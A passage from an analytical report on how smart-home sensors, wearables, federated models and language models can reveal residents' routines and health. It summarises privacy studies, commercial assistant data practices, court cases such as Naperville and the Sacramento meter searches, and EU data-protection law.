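The attack also depends on assumptions that favour the attacker. It assumes the server knows the model's design, learning rate and batch size, which is realistic because the server normally chooses them. The need for small batches is not much of an obstacle either, since the server can ask for them. It is more doubtful that each home would send the result of a single step on a single batch, or that the attacker would have similar data for training the second model. In these tests, that data came from the same data sets. The study did not test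 updates that combine many steps, which should be harder to invert.

### Recognising participants in federated activity recognition

An attacker may be able to tell from a shared model who took part in training it, without reconstructing any readings. Presotto, Civitarese and Bettini tested this in *Preliminary Results on Sensitive Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition* (2022), using recordings from 60 people who carried a smartphone in a trouser pocket while standing, walking, jogging, jumping and sitting. They used data from 15% of the people to initialise the model, and half of the rest took part in 30 rounds of federated learning.

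The attack model examined the shared model's confidence, error and gradients for each sample. It assigned a membership probability near 1 to most samples from participants and near 0 to most samples from outsiders. It also recognised participants from recordings not used in training, so the shared model had apparently learned something about how these people move, beyond the particular samples.

The researchers also tested whether they could tell if a participant had contributed data on a specific activity. They could for walking but not for sitting, where the average probability was about 0.5 for everyone. People walk differently but sit in much the same way, so the differences that make gait useful for re-identification also make it detectable in a shared model. Presotto and colleagues doubt that the result for walking would hold in a much larger group, where many people walk alike.

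The test design makes the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. The researchers trained the attack on part of the real training data, which an outsider would not have, and they describe this as a worst case. Some of the tests also covered very few people. But the attack needs only the shared model, which every participant receives, so hiding the individual updates from the server does not prevent it.

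A server that does see the individual updates can learn more about a wearer. *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a curious server that saves the model one wearer's device sends back in each round. The server also holds some recordings from that wearer and some from other people. A model that has just trained on one wearer usually classifies that wearer's movements with high confidence and other people's with less. The researchers trained a classifier on this difference and used it to sort recordings of unknown origin into the wearer's and other people's.

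The classifier was up to 92% accurate across five public data sets. If half the recordings came from the wearer, guessing would be 50% accurate. This attack is a form of re-identification because it links a nameless recording to the account that sent the update. It works because the model a device sends back stays personalised until the server averages it with the others.

### What a device still sends out

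Running a finished model on the device avoids sending raw readings or updates, but the device still has to send something if anyone else is to use the result. *Sensor Privacy as a Spectrum* (Paul, Bovero and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an extremely limited output reveals. Eleven people wore motion sensors on both wrists, both ankles and in a front pocket while they walked, jogged, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down. A small program inside the sensor chip reduced the motion signal to a stream of yes/no answers, such as "shaking" or "not shaking".

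The attacker tried to identify which of the seven activities the wearer was doing, first from short windows in random order and then from windows in their real order. In a second set of tests, the attacker could also read the raw signals. In the table, the ranges in the first column cover different window lengths, and those in the second cover different amounts of background information about the wearer. Random guessing would score 14% if all seven activities were equally common.

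| What the attacker sees | Order unknown | Order known |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no output only | 30–35% | 56–67% |
| Yes/no output and accelerometer | 59–66% | 92–97% |
| Yes/no output, accelerometer and gyroscope | 65–70% | 97–99% |

The scores in the first row are low because a single yes/no answer allows only two different guesses, one for "yes" and one for "no". With seven equally common activities, nobody could be right more than 2/7 of the time, or 29%. The measured scores are slightly higher, probably because a window holds several answers or because some activities were more common than others.

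The order of the answers adds information that no single answer contains. Walking produces a regular rhythm of yes and no, sitting produces a long run of the same answer, and a change between activities leaves a visible break. When the attacker knew the order, the yes/no answers were about as revealing as raw accelerometer readings whose order was unknown. The routines that Lee and colleagues reconstructed show that motion sensors and door contacts have the same weakness.

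The attacker does not need labelled data from the same device either. Paul and colleagues trained attack models on two public collections of smartphone recordings and applied them unchanged to the yes/no streams of their own volunteers. Accuracy was 49% to 63%, with fewer activities to choose from. An attack trained on one part of the body also worked almost as well on another, at 66.4% against 67.6%. With the raw accelerometer signal, the same change of position cut accuracy from 97.1% to 76.0%. A crude output therefore reveals less in total, but attacks trained on it transfer more easily to new people and devices.

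The yes/no stream was less useful to the attacker for finer movements. On a different data set with 21 arm gestures, the attacker identified the gesture from this stream 26% of the time, compared with 86% from the raw signals and 5% by guessing. Processing on the device therefore protects the wearer, but how much depends on what the device sends and how precisely an observer can order it in time. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only eleven volunteers. The attacker was least accurate when the researchers supplied extra facts such as body measurements, which should not have made guessing harder.

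Instead of a label, some devices send an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the signal for other software. An embedding can reveal more than the signal appears to contain. When the researchers trained an embedding of wrist and thigh movements alongside skeleton data derived from video, the attacker's accuracy on gestures rose from 55.2% to 67.9%. Training on deliberately mismatched pairs still gave 65.0%, so most of the gain came from the additional training and about three percentage points came from pairing the right recordings.

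The embeddings were much less useful for recognising people. When the researchers looked for the same kind of personal signature in two data sets recorded with different devices, the embeddings grouped mainly by data set and only weakly by person. They expect the risk to be higher when both recordings come from the same type of device in the same position, as is usual when a company sells all its customers the same wristband.

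## Language models that interpret household records

In most of the experiments so far, an attacker first had to build something, such as a classifier, a set of labelled recordings or a few dozen shadow models. A large language model removes most of that work. Someone can upload a log and ask in ordinary words what the resident does all day. The model needs no labelled examples from the home and no special training in activity recognition, because the text it was trained on already contains a great deal about how people live. It uses that general knowledge to fill gaps in the log, and it describes the person in plain text instead of giving a label or a probability.

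### From a log to a description of the resident

Raw readings make a poor prompt. The example household's kettle plug, if it reports every ten seconds, produces about 240,000 readings in four weeks, nearly all of them zero. So ordinary software, or code that the language model writes for itself, shortens the log first. The last row of this table shows the kind of answer a model might then give:

| Step | Result |
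|---|---|
| Event log, Tuesday | 06:49:31 bed empty. 06:55:10 kettle plug 2,870 watts. 08:05:20 front door open. 08:19:00 heart rate 104, 112 steps in the last minute. |
| Daily summary | Up once at 03:14. Out of bed at 06:49, kettle at 06:55, left at 08:05, back at 17:52. |
| Four-week summary | Wakes at 06:52 on average on weekdays. Out at 10:30 on 18 of 20 weekdays, home at 18:30 on 16. Leaves the bed 1.1 times a night. |
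| Guess | Lives alone, has a regular office job and walks part of the way there. The home is usually empty on weekdays from about half past eight to half past five. |

The counting in the middle rows is the same as in the older methods. The guess combines empty hours, which the sensors support, with an office job, which comes from general knowledge. Most people who keep such hours have an office job, but a student or somebody caring for a parent during the day could leave the same log. Somebody who reads only the finished text cannot tell which statements rest on readings. People add details in the same way, as the caption about Paul and his hall light showed, but a model can do it for thousands of homes at little cost.

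### GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024

In May 2024, researchers tested whether a person without technical training could extract routines with GPT-4's ordinary chat window. They uploaded logs from two CASAS flats, along with a simple prompt that described the file and the output they wanted. For a single day in the first flat, they compared GPT-4's timeline with labels that they had cleaned up by hand:

| Time | GPT-4's description | Hours that were right |
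|---|---|---|
| 00:00–06:00 | Sleep | 6 of 6 |
| 06:00–09:00 | Waking up, morning routine, breakfast | 3 of 3 |
| 09:00–12:00 | Various activities | 2 of 3 |
| 12:00–19:00 | Lunch, work or leisure, evening routine, dinner | 0 of 7 |
| 19:00–22:00 | Relaxation | 3 of 3 |
| 22:00–24:00 | Night routine | 0 of 2 |

That is 14 of 24 hours, but nine of the 14 were sleep before six and relaxation in the evening, which can be guessed without a log. GPT-4 reported a lunch and a dinner although the kitchen sensors recorded nothing at those times. It also missed the period when the resident was out, which much simpler methods can detect.

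GPT-4 did worse on a week of data. Most attempts produced gaps or impossible times such as "12:00–12:00", and the researchers obtained only one usable weekly routine. They checked its ten entries against each of the seven days, and only 11 of the 70 checks were correct. Six of those 11 were for relaxing at seven in the evening.

GPT-4 had mixed results in detecting unusual events. In the second flat, it found both anomalies in the week, a door that stood open for more than an hour and an office light that stayed on for more than ten hours. In the first flat, it reported only events that had not happened.

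The researchers repeated the one-day test in November 2024 with the newer GPT-4o, which did much worse. It listed some activities as lasting one minute and left long stretches of the day empty. A longer, structured prompt with several weeks of labelled data mostly made the results worse for both models, even though that data included the day being tested. The chat tool may have cut off part of the long input without warning.

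In the most revealing test, the researchers told the two models to carry on without a data file. Both produced a believable timeline of a day, and they did the same on request for a baker, a student and a shift worker. A believable timeline is therefore not evidence that a model has used the log. The researchers concluded that easy access to language models did not by itself increase the privacy risk. That conclusion was fair for these two models, but both are now old, and it may not hold for newer ones.

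### Spotting the unusual with newer models

*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 4,400 normal and anomalous examples of smart-home data. Some were snapshots of 62 devices, in which an anomaly might be a heater and an air conditioner running together. Others were sequences of 20 to 4,732 events, in which an anomaly might be a tap running for too long. The normal examples came partly from real homes and partly from GPT-5, and the researchers made the anomalous ones by editing normal ones.

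Half of the examples were anomalous, so a program that always answered "anomalous" would have an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. The accuracies here follow from the published recall and false-positive rates:

| Model | Snapshots: F1 | Snapshots: accuracy | Sequences: F1 | Sequences: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "anomalous" | 66.7% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 69.2% | 67.6% | 56.4% |
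| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.3% | 77.8% | 66.8% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 66.1% | 59.3% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 81.7% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 on sequences, 67.6%, but it flagged 78.2% of the normal sequences, and flagging every sequence would have scored less than a point lower. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four models on both kinds of example, but it had written some of the normal examples, which may have helped it. Overall, these models interpreted single moments fairly well, but long histories only slightly better than chance.

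In a smaller test with 50 examples of each kind, adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised the average F1 to 80.8% on snapshots and 71.2% on sequences. Zou and colleagues also shortened long logs by removing repeated and uninformative events, which cut the text by more than half and left most models' scores about the same or better. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the table probably understates what a current model can do with the same logs.

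Every sequence came with a short description of the household, such as "night shift worker" or "family on vacation". Without it, nobody could tell whether a kitchen light at three in the morning is unusual. An assistant meant to detect when something is wrong therefore depends on information about the household's habits, as the late-waking alert does.

### A small model inside the home

A language model can interpret a household log without the log going to a large company's servers. In *Knowledge Graph-Guided Temporal Behavior Interpretation with a Local LLM Agent*, Hu, Chen and Wang (2026) used a version of Qwen2.5 with only half a billion parameters. They collected data with Home Assistant, free software that connects smart devices, running on a small Raspberry Pi computer. A presence sensor divided one person's living space into zones for rest, work, storage, the entrance and the window.

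The system follows nearly the same steps as the example above:

1. Software converts the sensor history into a daily summary, with the time spent in each zone and the number of moves between zones.
2. It groups several consecutive days into a window and works out how the window differs from the resident's recent baseline.
3. It turns the differences into short structured facts, such as "work-area time increasing".
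4. The language model reads the summaries and facts, chooses a description such as "short-term fluctuation" and explains it in a few sentences.

The structured facts raised the share of five-day descriptions that agreed with the researchers' reference from 27% to 82%. Those percentages fit a sample of only 11 windows, so the improvement is from three to nine. The windows must also overlap, because the test period lasted 26 days. Agreement was easier because the reference combined what people knew about those days with the same kind of sensor evidence that the prompt contained.

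Hu and colleagues also used 220 days from Aruba, a CASAS home with one resident. After fine-tuning on these data, the model chose the expected description 68% of the time, up from under 1%. But the expected descriptions came from rules applied to the sensor features, so this score mainly measures how well the model learned to reproduce the rules and does not show that the descriptions were true of the resident.

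In one case, a resident spent more time in the work area and less time resting during a period that included holidays. The fine-tuned model, which had not been given information about the holiday, described the seven-day window as "gradually work intensive". Local processing keeps the log at home, but the description can still expose the resident, as other on-device outputs can.

### Priva-See and the data on a phone

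The largest measurement of what language models infer about individuals uses phones instead of home sensors. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) presents an app called Priva-See, which 465 American adults installed on their own phones. The app read their calendar, contacts, current location and ten photos, plus reminders on iPhones. Two openly available Llama models then made guesses about each person, without training on that person's data. Another step picked the five guesses most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. The process took under three minutes on average.

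Location was the most common subject of the inferences (24.7%), followed by finances (17.4%) and relationships (11.3%). Medical conditions made up 8.5%, mental health 2.6% and reproductive health 0.3%. Together, these three health categories covered about one inference in nine, or slightly fewer if some inferences belonged to two of them. One participant confirmed an inference that named both an attention disorder and the medicine taken for it.

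Participants rated each inference themselves:

| Rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Radway and colleagues compare this with data brokers, who placed people in the right age and gender group only 24.4% of the time in an earlier study. The comparison favours Priva-See, because a broker had to answer a fixed question about everybody, while Priva-See could choose what to guess about each person. Some guesses were also easy to get right. Nearly a quarter were about "you or someone close to you", which covers a lot of people, and Radway and colleagues did not test how often a guess would fit a randomly chosen participant. On the other hand, the models were older open ones given ten photos and a few minutes, and a large company could use far more.

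A third of the model's inaccuracies were wrong assumptions about income, often because it inferred income from a person's neighbourhood. These errors may have been more common than they would be in the general population because the sample included many people on low incomes. Another 18.7% of inaccuracies were about timing, such as treating something that had already ended as current. In 11.9%, the fact was correct but applied to somebody else. For example, the model inferred from one participant's photos that they had a connection to a horse, but the person next to the horse was the participant's daughter.

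Models would probably attribute information to the wrong person more often with household sensors, which often don't identify who triggered them. Phone data are also much easier to interpret. A calendar entry containing the word "ultrasound" strongly suggests a pregnancy, whereas four bed exits in a night have many possible explanations. The Priva-See percentages therefore don't show how accurate guesses from sensor logs would be.

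Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some worried about who might act on a mistake. One participant, who described being "so broke", did not want a burglar to infer a high income.

### What Google and Amazon keep

Commercial home assistants hold both device readings and the words people speak to them. Google's privacy documentation lists motion, light, temperature and humidity among the sensor data the company saves, and on some devices Google derives sleep information from these readings. When someone enters the room after a long absence, Google's thermostat treats them as having just woken up or come home. Gemini for Home, Google's language-model assistant, also stores transcripts of requests, the members of the home, the status of devices, and anything a user asks it to remember.

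Google now sells a service much like the log-to-text steps above for homes with its cameras. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, subscribers to the more expensive plan receive a written "Home Brief" every evening about what happened at home that day. They can also search the video history in plain language. Google's *Gemini for Home* gives "What time did the kids get home?" as a sample question. Only adults with administrator rights can use these features, and they can exclude individual cameras. The descriptions may include a partner, a child or a cleaner without these rights.

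Amazon's assistant, Alexa, has for years detected when homes are empty, as a convenience to customers. Amazon's *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (2020) describes how Alexa learns from when customers speak to it and use their devices, and can then switch off lights when it has "a hunch that no one is home". The feature is on by default, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. The newest version, Alexa+, also remembers personal details from conversation. Amazon gives the example of a user whose daughter is vegetarian and whose partner eats no gluten.

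The two companies' rules for storage and training compare as follows:

| | Google | Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* |
|---|---|---|
| How long requests stay | 18 months by default. Users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. With the history setting off, up to 24 hours. | Users can choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months. If they save no voice recordings, transcripts stay for 30 days. |
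| Whether requests train models | Yes, including generative models, while the history setting is on | Yes |
| Whether people review some of them | Yes | Yes, an "extremely small sample" |
| What can outlast the deletion of requests | Records of direct use, such as manual thermostat changes, until the user deletes the account | Preferences, notes and records of actions, as well as systems trained on the data |

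Over eighteen months, a resident who asks the speaker to switch off the bedroom light every night leaves about 550 bedtimes in the history, compared with the 28 nights behind the example household's baseline. The last row for Amazon matches the earlier point that a model can remain after its log is gone. Google makes an exception for guests the assistant cannot identify and doesn't train its models on their recordings or transcripts.

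Google also doesn't use home sensor readings or conversations with Gemini for Home to personalise advertisements, although it may use the text of requests to its older Assistant. Amazon may pass details to other companies. In an example from its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, a user has talked about snorkelling gear and beaches, and their music service receives this information to build a holiday playlist.

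Other people in the home have less control over this. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), the account holder agrees on behalf of everyone who uses Alexa on the account. Anyone using a supported device on that account can access notes that somebody has asked Alexa+ to remember, according to Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+*. If a resident tells the kitchen speaker to remember a clinic appointment, a flatmate could learn about it by asking Alexa+.

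### Keeping the profile at home

HomeLLaMA, the assistant in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, is designed to offer the same personal service without sending the profile out of the home. It runs a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a computer in the home. After each conversation, the model writes a short profile with a topic, a preference, the user's command and the plan the user approved. For example, the command "I am thirsty" might produce the topic "coffee", the preference "latte" and a plan that uses the coffee machine. The software merges similar profiles and gives the model the three most relevant ones with each new command.

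This kind of memory takes few resources and is easy for the user to check. Anyone who gets into the home computer can also read the preferences without model inversion, because they are written out.

Small models are worse than large ones at understanding vague commands. To narrow the gap, the researchers fine-tuned HomeLLaMA on 14,000 examples that GPT-4 helped write, then scored how well it chose devices for 100 test commands. The score is the number of correct devices minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number the assistant named. If it names four devices and three are correct, it scores (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. HomeLLaMA scored 0.51 to 0.55, similar to an assistant based on GPT-3.5 and below those based on GPT-4. The measure doesn't penalise omissions, so an assistant that names only one device scores 1 if that device is correct.

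When the local answer is not good enough, the user can choose to ask a cloud model. HomeLLaMA then removes personal information from the command and hides the command among 2 to 19 invented ones. The researchers asked GPT-4 to act as an attacker and pick out the real command. Its success rate was far below the 100% expected with no decoys, and it fell further with more decoys. Random guessing is a better baseline, and it succeeds 20% of the time with four decoys and 5% with 19.

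Watching many rounds of commands did not help the attacker. But the 100 test commands covered many different situations, and real households repeat commands. If a resident asks the cloud to dim the bedroom lights at eleven every night, that request will appear in every night's batch while the decoys change, so after a week it should be easy to spot.

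## Who can use these inferences, recorded cases and the law

The parties best placed to learn about a household usually already have access to its records through a contract, an app or a legal power, so they rarely need to attack anything. Most of the documented harm has come from records far cruder than the models in the experiments, such as a monthly electricity total or a stored video.

### Device makers and advertisers

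A device maker usually receives the sensor stream and often runs the model too, so it has all three routes of exposure. In the Italian project for people with mild cognitive impairment, Bettini and colleagues name the hospital as the data controller, the party that decides why and how others use the data. But the hospital could not keep patients' names from the device makers.

Advertisers typically get their data from the device's maker. A television maker, for example, can record what is on the screen instead of inferring it from electricity use. In 2017 the television maker Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle a complaint by New Jersey and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. They alleged that software on 11 million televisions had recorded what people watched, second by second, and that Vizio had sold the records with details such as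 age, income and household size attached.

Company staff can also misuse their access. In 2023 the FTC alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's camera company, had watched thousands of videos of female customers in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully, along with any models and algorithms built from them. The requirement to delete models is more unusual than the requirement to delete videos, and it addresses the problem that a model can remain after the data used to build it is gone.

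### Utilities and the police

A utility needs meter readings to send bills, so the legal disputes have been about how detailed those readings may be and who else may see them. The leading American case on the first question is the Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity utility. The city installed meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but that meter recorded the same data.

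A group of residents argued that this was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts government searches. The federal appeals court agreed that it was a search. In 2001 the Supreme Court had held that police search a home when they point a thermal camera at it from outside, and the judges found the meter data at least as revealing. They reasoned that a choice "imposed by fiat is no choice at all", rejecting the city's argument that residents share the data voluntarily when they buy electricity.

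The judges nevertheless found the search reasonable. Utility staff collected the readings for purposes unrelated to crime, and city rules required police to get a warrant or court order before seeing them. The judges weighed this limited intrusion against the benefits of faster repairs, cheaper power and a more stable grid. They warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave police easier access. The case ended before trial, so the court assumed that the residents' claims about what the readings reveal were true and did not test them.

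Police had easier access in Sacramento. According to EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers represent the customers who sued, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District searched its records with the police for more than a decade to find people growing cannabis. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) repeats EFF's count of over 33,000 tips. In 2014 the threshold for suspicion was 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly what three and a half of the example household's kettles would use if they boiled day and night, and it later fell. The utility's own analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use.

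The number of tips does not show how many of the homes were growing cannabis, so nobody can calculate the method's precision from it. At least one customer reports a false positive. In the sworn *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen* (2025), Nguyen says that two sheriff's deputies without a warrant pushed their way into his home, searched it and found nothing. In its *First Amended Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint* (2022), the Asian American Liberation Network alleges that police once passed on only the Asian names from one of the utility's lists. The court did not rule on that allegation.

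In the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January, the judge found that the utility had broken a California law on the confidentiality of customers' electricity data. Police had regularly requested data on whole postcodes, using a form that the utility had drafted with the words "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. The utility must stop handing over such data when there is no ongoing investigation. But the judge granted relief to only two customers, rejected their claim under the state constitution and made no order against the police. Customers in a state without a similar statute might therefore have lost.

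An old mechanical meter could also supply a monthly total. The case shows that a utility can put all its customers under suspicion, but it is weak evidence that police already use the detailed inferences that smart meters allow.

Police also obtain records of a particular person or home during an investigation. In Connecticut, Richard Dabate told police that an intruder had shot his wife in 2015. Her Fitbit had recorded her moving around well after the time he gave, and a jury convicted him of murder in 2022. In a 2015 Arkansas case, investigators relied partly on a smart water meter that showed heavy use during the night a man died, and they suspected that somebody had been washing away evidence. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge in 2017 because the evidence had more than one reasonable explanation. The Fitbit data was stronger evidence because it contradicted a specific statement, whereas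 the water reading was incriminating only if the investigators' explanation was correct.

### Insurers, landlords and employers

Insurers mostly get wearable data because customers agree to share it. In 2018 the American life insurer John Hancock added to all its policies an optional programme that rewards customers for recording healthy behaviour. US law stops most health insurers from charging people more because they are ill, but life insurers may take health into account, so an inferred diagnosis is worth more to them.

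The best-documented case of insurers using sensor data without customers' clear knowledge comes from cars. In 2025 the FTC alleged that General Motors had sold records of drivers' locations and habits without proper consent, and that insurers used reports based on such data to refuse cover or set prices. No comparable case appears to exist for home sensors, but their data would follow the same path, from a device maker through a broker to an insurer.

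Landlords gain access by choosing the equipment and holding the administrator's account. In 2019, tenants in a Manhattan building who feared that a new app-controlled lock would track their movements received ordinary keys in a settlement. They did not have to show that the landlord had used the records, so the case shows concern about tracking more than actual tracking.

An employer can receive data through a wellness programme, and the re-identification experiments show how such data could be matched to supposedly anonymous health records. So far, this matching has only been demonstrated in experiments. Workers have, however, provided evidence of employers monitoring them in their own homes.

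### People who work in monitored homes

For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), He, Lei and colleagues interviewed 18 domestic workers in the United Kingdom, such as nannies, carers and cleaners. All of them regularly encountered smart cameras or speakers with AI features both at an employer's home and in their own, and all were concerned about the cameras at work. One live-in nanny said there was a camera in her bedroom at a previous job.

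Some participants objected more to automatic interpretation than to being filmed. Cameras that detect crying, for example, log when a baby cried, and an employer can compare the log with how quickly the nanny responded. The nanny usually cannot see the log, change the settings or add that she was holding another child at the time. The Chemnitz researchers found the same ambiguity in simple sensor readings, but here the disagreement is between an employer and an employee.

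Records also remain after a worker leaves. Some workers found traces of their predecessors in an employer's smart speaker, including stored voice histories. One asked, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" A speaker that stores data on the household's habits may also hold data on a nanny who left a year ago, and she has no account she could use to check.

Participants said that recruitment agencies sided with employers and offered no advice on privacy, and that contracts mentioned "CCTV" without explaining that the cameras also analysed behaviour. Workers whose visas depended on the job felt unable to object to the cameras. One participant persuaded an employer to move a camera out of a bedroom, but others who asked were refused. Several also saw benefits in the cameras, because a recording can clear a worker who is wrongly accused.

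The interviews by He and colleagues cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited people who already worked near such devices, and they did not inspect the devices or speak to employers or agencies. Some workers may have overestimated what the software could infer, but their fear still changed how they behaved. They turned their backs to the camera, lowered their voices or avoided personal conversations, and some switched off the AI features in their own homes.

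Articles 13 and 14 of the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European data protection law, require employers to tell workers about monitoring. He and colleagues mistakenly attribute this duty to Article 15, which gives people a right to see their data. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities. A paid nanny's employer may well not be exempt, but a cleaner who wanted to rely on the regulation might first have to argue that the exemption doesn't apply.

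### Partners, housemates and burglars

Partners usually need no technical skill to spy through a household device, because they set it up or know the password. In 2018 an English court jailed a man for 11 months for stalking after he listened to his estranged wife through a wall-mounted tablet that controlled the heating and lights in the family home. He still had access after moving out. Stephenson and colleagues, as summarised by He and colleagues, found that survivors of domestic violence struggle to detect and stop such abuse because the devices are opaque, several people share them, and legal and practical support is weak.

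Household inferences make it easier for an abusive partner to control someone without watching them directly. The partner can learn of a change in routine the day it happens from a late-waking alert or an "away" status. Data protection law has a household exemption, so it offers little help against a partner who reads the app. Stalking and harassment laws can apply, but somebody first has to notice the monitoring and prove it.

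Even in homes without abuse, one person tends to control the devices. A participant in the British interviews said that her father was the only administrator of the family's cameras and decided alone which recordings to keep, share or delete.

The evidence that burglars could use these inferences comes only from demonstrations, such as monitoring one flat's wireless traffic and detecting empty homes from meter readings. No court case appears to document a burglary planned with either method. Ringing the doorbell is an easier and more up-to-date way to check whether anyone is home. The more likely danger is a leak from a company that holds schedules for thousands of homes, which would let thieves choose targets without visiting any of them.

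### When an inference counts as health data

The GDPR forbids organisations to process health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Three rulings by the EU Court of Justice suggest that a conclusion about someone's health drawn from their movement or electricity use counts as health data.

The first, case C-184/20 (2022), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption rule that put declarations of private interests online. Some of them named the person's spouse or partner. The judges held that publishing a partner's name counts as processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The same reasoning applies to health data, which fall under the same article of the GDPR.

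In 2023, in a case about Meta's tracking of people on other websites (C-252/21), the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data apply even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. In 2024, in a case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon (C-21/23), the court held that an order for a non-prescription medicine is health data even though the customer may be buying it for somebody else. It is enough that the medicine is, with a certain degree of probability, for the customer.

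Under these rulings, a company that uses household models can't escape the rules by pointing out that its predictions are unreliable. Suppose a wristband company flags 100 customers as likely to have a disease and is wrong about 86 of them. It would still be processing health data about all 100.

Raw readings are harder to classify. If every record from which somebody could deduce an illness were health data, a utility would need a special exception to send a bill, since night-time consumption can be a sign of broken sleep. In the pharmacy case, the court's adviser argued for a stricter test that required a more certain link to the person's health, but the judges did not follow him. None of the three cases involved a stream of sensor readings, so it is unclear how far the principle reaches. Data from a bed pad sold to monitor sleep and heart rate are almost certainly covered. Electricity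 meter readings probably are not until somebody analyses them for signs of illness, but the 2023 ruling makes that boundary hard to defend.

### Whether a model is personal data

The GDPR applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A table of one customer's waking times, stored under the customer's account, clearly qualifies. The weights of a neural network, which nobody can read directly, are a less obvious case.

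The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out in its Opinion 28/2024 when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. There must be only an insignificant chance that somebody could extract the training data or obtain them through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators have to judge this case by case. The board holds that a model built to provide information about the people in its training data cannot be anonymous. One of its examples is a model adapted to one person's voice recordings in order to imitate that voice.

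A model fitted to one household closely resembles the voice example, since its purpose is to reproduce the residents' habits. The personal layer that predicts where a student will go next, or a baseline showing that someone wakes late, is therefore very likely to be personal data wherever a company stores it. The argument is weaker for a general model trained on thousands of homes, but the attacks on London meter models show that a company can't assume a fine-tuned one is anonymous.

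Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in 2024, arguing that large language models do not store personal data because they hold only statistical relations between fragments of words. Even if that is right for a model trained on the internet, it gives little support to a company whose model is personalised for one customer. The board's opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts.

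### What residents can ask for

In the EU, the GDPR gives rights to the person the data are about. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives rights to the user of a connected product, meaning the person or business that owns, rents or leases it. Users can obtain the data the product generates free of charge, where possible continuously and in real time, and can have them sent to another company. Products first sold after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to give users direct access to the data where feasible.

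The two laws treat readings and inferences differently:

| What the resident asks for | Sensor readings | Inferences and baselines |
|---|---|---|
| A copy, under the GDPR's right of access | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion, under the GDPR | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| Transfer to another company, under the GDPR | Yes, if the company relies on consent or a contract | No, according to regulators' guidance |
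| Data from the product, under the Data Act | Yes | Generally no |

To protect companies' investment, the Data Act leaves out information that they derive with their own complex algorithms. The example resident could therefore take four weeks of bed-pad readings to a competitor, which would have to build a new baseline from them. It could do this quickly, so the exclusion protects the first company's software more than the privacy of the resident's habits.

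The Data Act also bars the new company from using the readings to profile the resident unless the requested service needs this. The largest platforms, including Google and Amazon, cannot receive data through this route.

Guests, cleaners and most partners who neither own nor rent the device are not users under the Data Act, but they appear in the data that a user can request. The company needs a legal basis under the GDPR to release readings about anyone other than that user, but with motion sensors it often can't know whose readings they are.

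### Changes under negotiation in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several related laws. The part that postpones deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), but the data part is not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The Council, Parliament and Commission then have to negotiate a common text.

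The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states refused after the EU's data protection authorities objected. The member states instead added a rule on pseudonymised data, which are records with a code in place of a name. As Cornelißen describes it, such data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind the codes, but would become personal again if that recipient passed them to somebody who can. This largely follows the Court of Justice, which held in September 2025 (C-413/23 P) that whether such data are personal depends on who holds them.

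Under the rule, the university's analysts in the Italian project would still be covered by the GDPR because they work on the hospital's behalf. But if the hospital gave the same coded files to an outside company for its own research, the company could argue that they were not personal data in its hands. The outcome would depend on how easily the company could match the residents' walking or sleep data to named records, which the re-identification experiments suggest is sometimes feasible.

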